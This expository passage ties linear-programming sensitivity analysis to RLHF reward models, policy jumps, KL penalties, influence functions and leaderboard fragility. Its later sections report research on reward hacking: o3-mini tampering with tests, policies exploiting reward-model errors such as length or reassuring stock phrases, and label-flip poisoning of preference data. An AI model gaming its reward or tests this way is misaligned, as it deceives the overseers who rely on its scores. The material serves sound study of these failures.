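The best argument for sensitivity analysis is still that it shows people where to look. Panko describes inspections that took several days for a single spreadsheet, and nobody can give that much attention to every number in a large model. When the clerk records $4.20, the report directs the analyst to the profit on x, which can then be checked against an invoice. Varying the data can also expose errors when the answer looks correct. In Li and Hai's main experiment, almost a quarter of the errors that their tests could have detected left the optimal value unchanged, and the tests still caught 40.4 percent of those. Each failed test also identified the number or property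 at fault.

Brown and Rosenthal call classical sensitivity analysis "bunk" in practice because all the inputs can change together. They recommend solving the model again for many cases, now that solvers are so fast. This helps with the $6 error only if the cases cover a wide enough range. Trying profits from $5 to $7 returns the same plan every time, whereas a parametric run starting at $0 would also find the plan (20, 60). The analyst would still have to find out what x really earns.

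The optimizer's curse suggests which numbers in the report to check first. The solver selects activities whose numbers look good, so the analyst should check the largest activities in the plan for errors that make them look better than they are. When the profit on x is recorded as $6, its range is wide, but x accounts for $240 of the predicted $280. The analyst should therefore check that profit first, against sales records that weren't used to build the model. These checks won't reveal a missing limit on machine hours, so the analyst should also show the plan to the person who runs the machines.

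## Does a small error in a learned reward mean a small change in behaviour?

Sales records can settle what a unit of x earns, but no record shows how good one answer to a question is compared with another. Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems therefore estimate their objective from people's judgements and then optimize the estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

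1. People compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives any output a score, which stands in for human judgement.
3. Developers train a policy to produce outputs with high scores. A policy is a rule that maps a situation to a probability for each possible output, and here it is the language model itself.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference in score into the probability that people prefer output A to output B:

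P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73 percent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If all 100 prefer A, no finite lead fits best, because a larger lead always makes those choices more probable. A reward model must also score outputs that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) analyses a simple version, in which the score is a weighted sum of known features.

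In the factory's terms, the comparisons are the data, the expected score is the objective and the policy is the solution. The scores are also data for the third step, since they are its objective coefficients. For a single prompt with n possible outputs, that step is even a linear program, with scores r and probabilities p:

- maximize r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + rₙpₙ
- subject to p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 1
- all p ≥ 0

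Each corner is a policy that always gives one output, and the best corner gives the output with the highest score. Suppose 49 of 100 people prefer A to B. B's score is then 0.04 higher than A's, so the optimal policy always gives B. If two people switch from B to A, A leads by 0.04 and the optimal policy always gives A.

### The policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies this effect when a policy makes many decisions in a row. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if every later action is optimal. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a problem always has an optimal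 policy with no randomness, which corresponds to an optimum at a corner.

Xu starts from a standard result that if no reward changes by more than ε, no action's optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). To see why, let D be the largest change in any value. An action's value is its reward plus γ times the best value available at the next step. The reward changes by at most ε. The best next value changes by at most D, because the highest of several numbers can't change by more than the one that changes most. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, values change by at most ten times the reward error.

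The policy is stable too if one action is clearly best. Suppose its value exceeds the next best action's by Δ. Each of the two values can change by at most ε/(1 − γ), so their order can't change as long as 2ε/(1 − γ) is less than Δ. Like Wendell's tolerance, this limit covers errors in all the rewards at once.

Where actions tie, Xu proves that the policy can jump:

1. Take two actions that tie for best in some situation.
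2. Raise the value of the second by a tiny amount δ, and leave the other tied actions alone.
3. Work back to the rewards that would produce these values. Each reward is the action's value minus γ times the best next value, so the new rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ)δ.
4. The second action is now the only best one, however small δ is.

A policy that always took the first action must therefore switch completely. A policy that splits the probability evenly among the tied actions also jumps. If m actions are tied, it moves a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability to the action that becomes best, which is 90 percent when there are ten. The factory's plan jumps in the same way when x earns $4, although the best profit changes gradually.

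Xu also shows that a small change in the reward can remove actions from the optimal set but cannot add one that was clearly worse. A jump in behaviour therefore loses almost no reward, but it can still matter to users if the reward omits something they care about. For example, a reward that checks only the final answer gives the same score to sound reasoning and to an invented justification, so a tiny change elsewhere in the reward can determine which of them the policy produces.

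### What the experiments show

Xu tested the theory on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles text and images. Training used three classes of prompts (safety, human values and general matters), each with its own reward model. The experiment compared three trained models.

| Model | Reward models | Training prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original three | Original set |
| 2 | Safety reward model slightly modified, other two unchanged | Original set |
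| 3 | Original three | About 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

Human annotators had found the 200 prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports that Models 2 and 3 both performed very differently from Model 1 on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data.

These results fit the theory but do not establish that behaviour jumped. Xu does not state how far the safety scores moved, so readers cannot compare the change in behaviour with the change in reward. The experiment also lacks repeated runs with identical settings, which would show how much of the difference is random. Xu did find similar final performance with two different training frameworks, which suggests that random variation was modest. Even so, a comparison of two models cannot distinguish a jump from a steep but smooth response. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical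 validation.

The rest of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' studies. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests in nearly 80 percent of coding cases when the grader checked only whether the tests passed. In another, training Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers in mathematics raised its accuracy from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, but the share of responses that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. Both studies are good evidence that policies exploit what a reward leaves out, but neither tests a small change in reward. The same output can get very different scores from a grader that detects tampering and one that doesn't.

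Xu's example of a deliberate tie-breaker has a similar weakness. Researchers controlled the length of a model's reasoning by subtracting 0.0003 from the reward for each token above or below a target. Each deduction is tiny next to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, but a response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3.

### How much can a small error cost?

A complete change in behaviour can still be a cheap mistake. Suppose every reward is within ε of its true value, and the policy is optimal for the recorded rewards. Three comparisons limit the loss:

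- The policy's true value is at least its recorded value minus ε/(1 − γ), because the errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ).
- Its recorded value is at least that of the truly best policy, because it is the highest recorded value of all.
- The recorded value of the truly best policy is at least its true value minus ε/(1 − γ).

The policy therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true value. If the reward model scores each finished output once, only one reward can be wrong, so the limit is 2ε. For example, suppose output A is truly worth 0.70 and output B is worth 0.51. A reward model with errors of up to 0.1 could score them 0.60 and 0.61. The optimal policy under those scores always gives B instead of A, and loses 0.19.

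In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) proved a related result for policies that choose actions using estimates of their long-run values. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the loss is again at most 2ε/(1 − γ), equivalent to losing about 2ε at each step. They also warned that a policy with a small loss may still be far from succeeding. Agarwal and colleagues describe a navigation task in which reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so a policy that arrives after d steps has a value of γᵈ. If γ = 0.5 and the goal is ten steps away, that value is less than 0.001. A policy that never reaches the goal therefore loses less than 0.001, although it fails the task completely.

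A bigger limitation is that the bound requires the rewards to be accurate everywhere, while fitting a reward model makes them accurate on average at best. Suppose the best of 1,000 outputs is worth 1, and a model scores every output correctly except a worthless one, which it scores 5. The model's average error is only 0.005, but the policy that is optimal under its scores always produces the worthless output and earns 0 instead of 1.

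The average error can also grow during training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that the policy comes to produce outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. The comparisons in that data then provide little evidence of how accurate the scores are on the new outputs, where accuracy matters most.

The bound also implies that a serious loss requires a large error on outputs the optimizer can reach. If the policy loses an amount L on a single decision, the reward model must overrate the policy's outputs or underrate the best policy's outputs by at least L/2. Errors on outputs that neither policy gives are harmless. Unlike in PILOT4, many small errors can't add up to a serious failure here, because they affect only the objective and can't make the plan infeasible.

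### How a penalty smooths the jump

Most RLHF training doesn't maximize the score alone. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually a language model that developers have already trained on example answers. The penalty is a weight β, the KL weight, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy p and the starting model p₀:

KL = Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p₀(y)]

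The sum runs over all outputs y. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it becomes large when the policy favours outputs that the starting model rarely gives. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the known formula for the best policy under this penalty:

p(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two outputs, the odds of A against B are their starting odds times e^(A's reward lead/β). If the two start equally likely, the KL weight β is 0.1 and A's reward lead is 0.01, the odds are e^0.1, or about 1.105. The policy then gives A with probability 0.525, but without the KL penalty it would always give A.

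| Lead of A | No penalty | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.01 | KL weight 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.269 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.99995 | Almost exactly 1 |

In the earlier example, two people changed their minds and the optimal policy switched from B to A. With a KL weight of 0.1, the same change raises the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.60. With a KL weight of 1, the probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the same as the share of people who prefer A.

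Xu proves a general limit for an entropy bonus, a similar device that raises the objective when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. If rewards change by at most ε and the bonus has weight α, at most ε / (2α(1 − γ)) of the probability moves in any situation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a term that depends on the starting model. For a single decision, the same limit therefore applies to a KL penalty, with β in place of α. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) proves a comparable result, with the policy's sensitivity at most proportional to one over the weight.

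The protection therefore shrinks with the KL weight. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that weight, a reward lead of 0.1 makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if both start out equally likely. Xu's experiments also began with a KL weight of 0.001. For a single decision at that weight, Xu's limit allows all the probability to move once the reward error reaches 0.002. The response is mathematically smooth but almost as abrupt as a jump, much like that of the factory's plan with a tolerance of 2 cents.

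A larger KL weight can reduce accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained models on mathematics with a KL weight of 0.04 and found that this delayed the collapse of training. But accuracy was much lower than with the paper's proposed method, because the penalty kept the policy too close to the starting model.

The KL weight can also determine which output is more likely under the policy. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one output has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1, but the starting model produces the first about 6.7 times as often as the second. The second output becomes more likely than the first only when the KL weight is below about 0.13. An analyst could look for such crossing points by running a parametric analysis on the KL weight.

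The penalty also does not protect against large errors. With a KL weight of 0.1, if an output scores 2.1 higher than all the others, and the others score equally, its odds are multiplied by e^21, or about 1.3 billion. An output that the starting model gives once in a billion times would then appear more than half the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

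### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

A near tie between two outputs has the same effect as an exact tie if the lead is smaller than the error in the scores. This answers a possible objection to Xu's theory, that a reward model almost never gives two outputs exactly the same score. When 100 people compare two equally good outputs, the estimated lead has a standard error of 0.2. A lead of 0.04 is well within that, so another 100 people could easily reverse it. An analyst should therefore compare the lead with its likely error, just as a manager should compare a range with the likely error in the recorded profit.

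Exact ties are normal when a program marks each answer right or wrong, since every correct answer earns 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that infinitely many policies are then optimal, from one that always gives the same correct answer to one that varies among all of them. A KL penalty breaks the tie by favouring the policy that keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among correct answers. In Dymetman's example, the starting model gives three correct outputs with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones with 0.25 each. As the KL weight approaches zero, the optimal policy's probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for the correct outputs and zero for the wrong ones.

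But a right-or-wrong marker either accepts an answer or rejects it, so each mistake changes the reward by a full point. Xu's argument requires both a tie and a small change. Right-or-wrong rewards have many exact ties but few small errors, and the reverse is true of learned rewards. Both conditions occur together when developers add a minor term, such as a length penalty, to a right-or-wrong reward.

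Trained models tend to settle on one of several equally good options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose at random among options that should have been equally likely, and got the same option in more than 94 percent of calls. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that this collapse grows at every stage of training after the initial one, and lists possible causes. One is that the people who compare outputs favour typical text. If so, the options were never tied in the reward, and the policy favours the one with a slightly higher reward. The finding shows that training can greatly magnify a slight preference, but not that a slightly different reward would have produced a different favourite.

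### Training that stops short of the optimum

One objection is that Xu's theorems describe optimal policies, which actual training only approximates because developers use random samples of prompts and outputs and stop after a limited number of steps. Xu accepts this but expects the randomness to make policies less stable, since it constantly introduces small disturbances that can push a policy from one near-tied option to another.

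Stopping training early can also smooth the response to a reward error. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, under idealized training, the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes at a constant rate. If that rate equals the lead in reward, then after training for a time t the odds are the starting odds times e^(t × lead). A KL penalty with a weight of 1/t gives the same formula. With a lead of 0.01 and equal starting odds, the better output has a probability of 0.525 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 1,000. A small reward error would therefore shift the probabilities only slightly after a short run, but almost as abruptly as it shifts the optimum after a long one. This matters because, as Dymetman notes, some researchers now recommend dropping the KL penalty when they train models for long reasoning.

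A neural network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. In the example with three correct outputs, Dymetman compares two substitutes for it. The first is right 93 percent of the time and varies its answers in nearly the ideal proportions. The second is right 98 percent of the time but gives one answer in 88 percent of cases. At KL weights below about 0.06, the second has the higher objective value. If these were the only policies the network could represent, lowering the weight past that point would make the optimal policy jump from the first to the second, even with the penalty in place.

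## Would similar checks show that a trained AI system exploits errors in its reward?

The KL weight is itself a shadow price. Instead of subtracting a penalty for distance from the starting model, a developer can set a limit, K, on that distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the training problem with a limit:

- maximize the policy's expected score
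- subject to KL ≤ K

Lagrange's method replaces this with a single objective, the expected score minus β × (KL − K), where β is the multiplier on the limit. The term βK is constant, so we can drop it, which leaves the penalized objective with β as the KL weight. Each binding limit therefore has a KL weight that gives the same policy. By the envelope theorem, that weight is the rate at which the best expected score rises as the limit loosens.

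Suppose the starting model gives outputs A and B equally often, and A scores 0.1 higher. With a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy gives A with probability 0.731, at a KL distance of 0.111. Replacing the weight with a KL limit of 0.111 produces the same policy. Raising that limit by 0.01 lets the probability of A rise by about 0.01, which adds about 0.001 to the expected score. The limit's shadow price is therefore 0.1 per unit of distance. Once the limit reaches 0.693, the policy can give A every time and the shadow price falls to zero, as it does for machine hours above 120.

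With many outputs, the shadow price falls gradually as the limit rises. If the starting model's output scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best gain within a limit K is σ√(2K), and the shadow price is its derivative with respect to K, σ/√(2K). With σ = 1, raising the limit from 2 to 8 doubles the gain from 2 to 4 and halves the shadow price from 0.50 to 0.25. At a limit of 50, the gain is 10 and the shadow price is 0.10.

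All these figures are in the reward model's scores, so the shadow price is only as accurate as those scores. If people would rate A 0.1 lower than B, loosening the limit by 0.01 reduces true value by about 0.001, while the shadow price still indicates a gain of 0.001.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a ceiling on how much true value a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a particular prompt, the gain in true reward is at most:

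σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, which the proof assumes are normal and independent. If pM is 1,000, the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations, no matter how loose the limit is. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit by only about 2.3. A developer who calculates the shadow price from the reward model's scores won't notice this ceiling, because the shadow price stays positive beyond it.

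### Sweeps over optimization pressure

The counterpart of parametric analysis is a sweep, in which researchers vary the KL weight, the limit or the length of training and record how the policy performs. Loosening the limit only adds to the permitted policies, so the best achievable score from the reward model can never fall, whether or not the outputs improve. A useful sweep therefore also plots an independent measure of quality.

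In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a way to draw that curve using a fixed "gold" reward model instead of human judges. The gold model labeled pairs of outputs, a "proxy" reward model learned from those labels, and a policy trained on the proxy's scores. The gold model then scored the policy's outputs. Aouad and colleagues recount that the gold reward first rose in proportion to √K and then declined.

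Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Instead of training a policy, they mostly used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They raised N to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward reached. This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M, roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks and ln M explained 99.0 percent, too close to tell which is right. √M, which grows much faster, explained only 80.3 percent.

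Choosing the best of 8,192 answers applies mild pressure, equivalent to a KL distance of about 8. Actual training can go much further. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small language model to summarize posts and found that the gold reward peaked at a distance of about 100, then collapsed while the proxy's score kept rising. When they varied the KL weight, the gold reward collapsed at 0.001 under both the standard method and one they had designed to prevent such a collapse.

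Sweeps can also show that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work when a policy is trained against it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, with language models as judges choosing between pairs of drafts. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy, as rated by a larger gold model. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

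### Influence functions

A reward model is fitted to people's recorded votes, and an analyst can vary a vote by changing its weight, as ranging varies a profit. A weight of 1 counts the vote as usual, and a weight of 0 removes it. The analyst then fits the model by choosing the parameters θ that minimize the weighted sum of the votes' losses, where a vote's loss is high if the model gave it a low probability.

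At the minimum, the slopes of all the losses cancel out. Changing the weight of one vote upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the slopes cancel again. The rate of that shift is the influence function:

dθ/dwₙ = −H⁻¹gₙ

Here wₙ is the weight of vote n, gₙ is the slope of its loss, and H is the curvature of the total loss. The formula differentiates an optimum with respect to its data, much as x = 20 + t shows how the factory's plan changes with its machine hours.

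In the earlier case, 60 of 100 people prefer output A, which gives A a lead of 0.405. The curvature is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. A vote for A has a slope of −0.4, so removing one lowers the lead by about 0.4/24, or 0.017. A vote for B has a slope of 0.6, so removing one raises the lead by about 0.6/24, or 0.025. Refitting the model gives almost the same changes, 0.0168 and 0.0253. Votes for B have more influence because the fitted model gives them a lower probability.

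Adding up these effects is less accurate for larger changes. By the formula, an analyst would have to remove 25 votes for A to reverse the order, but removing 21 is enough, since that leaves 39 against 40. Influence functions can therefore quickly find the votes that matter, but only a new fit can confirm what happens without them.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, combined the two steps to test rankings of AI models. Their main example is Chatbot Arena, a public platform where a user submits a prompt, two language models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into one score per model. The data set had 57,477 votes, which makes about 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes to remove, so trying them all was impractical. The method narrows the search:

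1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Pair each model in the top group with each model outside it, and start with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Calculate every vote's influence on the gap between the two. Votes on other models count as well, because they affect the gap indirectly.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the gap open, up to a chosen share of the data.
5. Fit the scores again, exactly, and check whether the order has reversed.
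6. If it hasn't, go on to the next pair.

On a data set of about 50,000 votes, this took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena swapped its top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In each of the two votes that decided first place, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 which answer a typical user would have preferred, and it chose GPT-4's both times.

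| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

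MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also ranks only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

Removing two votes could change the leader on Chatbot Arena because the leading models were almost tied. This makes the result less alarming than it sounds, since choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal models does little harm. When Huang and colleagues excluded every match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes. When they instead removed 1 percent of the votes at random, or about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. Rankings that let models share a place when their confidence intervals overlap were harder to change but still fragile, since removing 29 votes altered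 the set of models in first place on Chatbot Arena.

A positive finding is certain because the exact refit confirms it, but the search can miss fragile rankings. Several votes may have a large effect when removed together even though none looks influential alone, a problem known as masking. The number of votes found is therefore an upper limit on the number needed to change the ranking. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar search and needed five removals on Chatbot Arena and 179 on Webdev Arena, compared with two and 18 for Huang and colleagues. The two studies treat ties differently, which may explain part of the gap.

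Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that reversing three votes or adding nine changed Chatbot Arena's leader. Changing MT-bench's leader took 46 reversals. Under a stricter test, the challenger had to lead by more than the confidence intervals of both models, which took about 13 times as many changes on average across the leaderboards.

### Applying the test to reward models

A leaderboard scores each model directly from votes about that model, whereas each vote used to train a reward model affects the scores of many outputs through shared parameters. No published study appears to have searched for the smallest set of votes that would reverse a reward model's preferences, but several have come close.

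Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to find bad labels in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public data set and reversed 6.56 percent of the labels to favour longer answers. They calculated each comparison's influence on the model's errors over a separate validation set, in which the better answer was always concise. Given one altered and one unaltered comparison, the method ranked the altered one as more suspicious about 80 percent of the time. When labels were altered to favour flattery instead, it did so 71 percent of the time.

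The method also worked on the original data, with no planted errors. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But the validation set has to target a particular fault. As few as 50 examples were enough, provided they came from similar data and illustrated the right bias, but an analyst has to suspect a fault to know which examples to collect. Min and colleagues already suspected a preference for length.

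Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, added a retraining step, using a 1-billion-parameter reward model and about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10 percent of comparisons with the most harmful influence raised the model's accuracy by 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Removing the 30 percent rated most helpful by a simpler measure reduced its accuracy to chance. Thirty percent is a far larger share than the handful of votes that reorder a leaderboard, but the study measured average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual preferences reverse.

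Other research tests the policy directly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that its accuracy dropped rapidly as more labels were reversed. Fewer reversals may be needed when an attacker chooses them than when they occur at random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites recent work in which reversing a small, carefully chosen set of comparisons steered training towards a policy of the attacker's choice. It also cites a proof that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a large number.

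### How far can the reward model change?

Ono and colleagues developed the closest analogue of ranging. A common training method generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's score with the group average. It makes outputs that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The researchers calculate how much the reward model would have to change before this adjustment reversed direction.

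They simplify the problem by changing only the reward model's last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. The smallest change in the weights that reverses the decision is then:

distance of the output's score from the group average / distance of its features from the group's average features

Suppose two outputs both score 0.2 above the average, but the features of one are at a distance of 4 from the group's average and those of the other are at a distance of 1. A change of 0.05 in the weights is enough to reverse the first output's update, while the second requires a change of 0.2. We therefore need more evidence to trust the same score when the output is unusual.

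Ono and colleagues use this figure to reduce the effect of fragile updates and reverse the most fragile ones. For the 1-billion-parameter summarizer, the gold model scored the trained policy's summaries above human-written ones 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 21.0 percent under standard training. On the same task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family, however, their method reached 66.0 percent and a rival method reached 78.3 percent.

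When used to detect exploited errors, this figure has the same weakness as the range for x when the clerk recorded $6. The output's score is in the numerator, so for given features, the more the reward model overrates an output, the safer its update looks. The figure is still somewhat informative. In these experiments, outputs with a larger margin more often received an update in the direction the gold model would have chosen, so large errors did not dominate.

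An analyst can also change the text instead of the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for rewordings that keep the meaning of two answers but reverse the reward model's preference between them. One method finds the words the score is most sensitive to, uses GPT-4o to replace them with synonyms, and repeats this until the preference reverses. In one example, a user said that getting drunk feels good. The reward model preferred a reply that suggested breathing exercises to one that approved of the drinking. After both replies were lightly paraphrased, it preferred the one that approved.

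Another method adds a stock phrase to each answer. On a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, the reward model correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July. The preference reversed when the right answer carried a warning that it might be misleading and the wrong answer carried a note calling it helpful and safe. This is weaker evidence than the paraphrases, since a person might reasonably mark down an answer with a false warning. But it reveals a shortcut that a policy could learn, because the policy could easily add a reassuring phrase to every answer.

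### When an exploited error looks stable

Suppose that people would rate output B 0.2 below output A, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 1.0 above. The starting model produces both outputs equally often, and the KL weight is 0.1. The best policy would produce B 12 percent of the time under the correct scores and 99.995 percent of the time under the mistaken ones.

A sensitivity check on this policy would show almost no change in B's probability. That probability changes with B's lead at a rate equal to the probability of B times the probability of A, divided by the KL weight. The rate is high near a tie but close to zero once B has almost all the probability.

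| B's lead in score | Probability of B | Fall in probability if the lead drops by 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.9933 | 0.0007 |
| 1.0 | 0.99995 | 0.000005 |

The check would therefore flag the harmless tie in the top row and pass the exploited error in the bottom row. Ranging would also miss the error, because B's lead would have to fall by 1.0 before A became as likely, so the policy seems to have plenty of room for error. Influence functions have the same problem if the analyst applies them to the policy's behaviour, since removing a vote that lowers B's lead by 0.017 changes B's probability by less than 0.00001.

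Looking at the scores instead of the probabilities avoids this saturation, but the scores may also look stable when the data change. Suppose the comparisons cover answers of 100 to 300 words, and people tend to prefer longer ones. A reward model that learns to add 0.005 for each word gives a 300-word answer a lead of 1.0 over a 100-word one, which matches people choosing it 73 percent of the time. The policy then starts writing 1,000-word answers, which the model scores 3.5 above the 300-word ones. If the slope is estimated from thousands of votes, removing a few hardly changes it, and even a 1 percent change in the slope would alter that lead by only 0.035. But none of the votes concerns a 1,000-word answer, and people may find one tedious. The straight line failed in the same way, because it fitted the data well but was wrong at the one decision the optimizer chose.

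Training tends to move a policy towards outputs like these, which the preference data hardly cover. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee its accuracy on such outputs. Ono and colleagues measured the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current outputs. Under standard training, it fell towards 50 percent, the accuracy expected from random guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting model.

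One response is to train several reward models and distrust outputs that they score differently. This helps when the models' errors differ. But in the example of the long answers, models trained on the same votes might all extrapolate the same trend, and Ono and colleagues cite evidence that policies still exploit a misleading feature when every model in the group rewards it.

### How researchers detected reward exploitation

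In the experiments by Ono and colleagues, the evidence came from the gold model, which played no part in training the policy. Besides the summarizers, they trained models to follow general instructions. Before training against the proxy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers beat human-written references 37.8 percent of the time by the gold model's scores. After standard reinforcement learning against the proxy, the figure fell to 26.9 percent.

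Raychev and colleagues saw a similar decline in story writing. They rated policies on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses in paired comparisons into a score. A policy trained with one of the reasoning judges rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size had reached 542. The researchers spotted the decline because they saved outputs every ten steps and had the gold model compare them.

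That gold model is also fallible. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched 79 percent of the votes on stories held out of its training. Raychev and colleagues caution that this figure doesn't show how well it judges stories written by an optimized policy, and a limited follow-up with a different AI judge was inconclusive. So they showed only that the policy got worse as measured by one particular model.

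In other systems, the reward is a rubric, and the policy can learn to satisfy its criteria without giving better answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent this by leaving out a random part of the rubric during training. In its medical experiments, the runs had almost the same best gold scores, from 30.6 to 31.5 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for the baseline. Their scores diverged only after the peak. The average gold score over the later part of training was 2 points above the baseline when 50 percent of the criteria were left out, and half a point below it when 60 percent were. No run lost reward on the full rubric, so a developer who watched only the training reward could not have told the runs apart.

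These were controlled experiments that included a gold model from the start. For a system that serves real users, the nearest substitute is to have people compare its current outputs with earlier ones. This is like checking the recorded profit on x against an invoice, and it works even if nobody knows which part of the reward is wrong.

### Where the analogy with linear programming breaks down

A solver's report lists the model's coefficients, and each one stands for something an analyst can look up, such as the profit on x. Min and colleagues calculated slopes for 42 million adjustable parameters in a reward model, but none of them stands for anything a person could check. The votes are easier to interpret, but there are thousands of them, and most contain no mistake. Even when every vote is honest, a policy can exploit the reward model that learned from them, as with the preference for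 longer answers.

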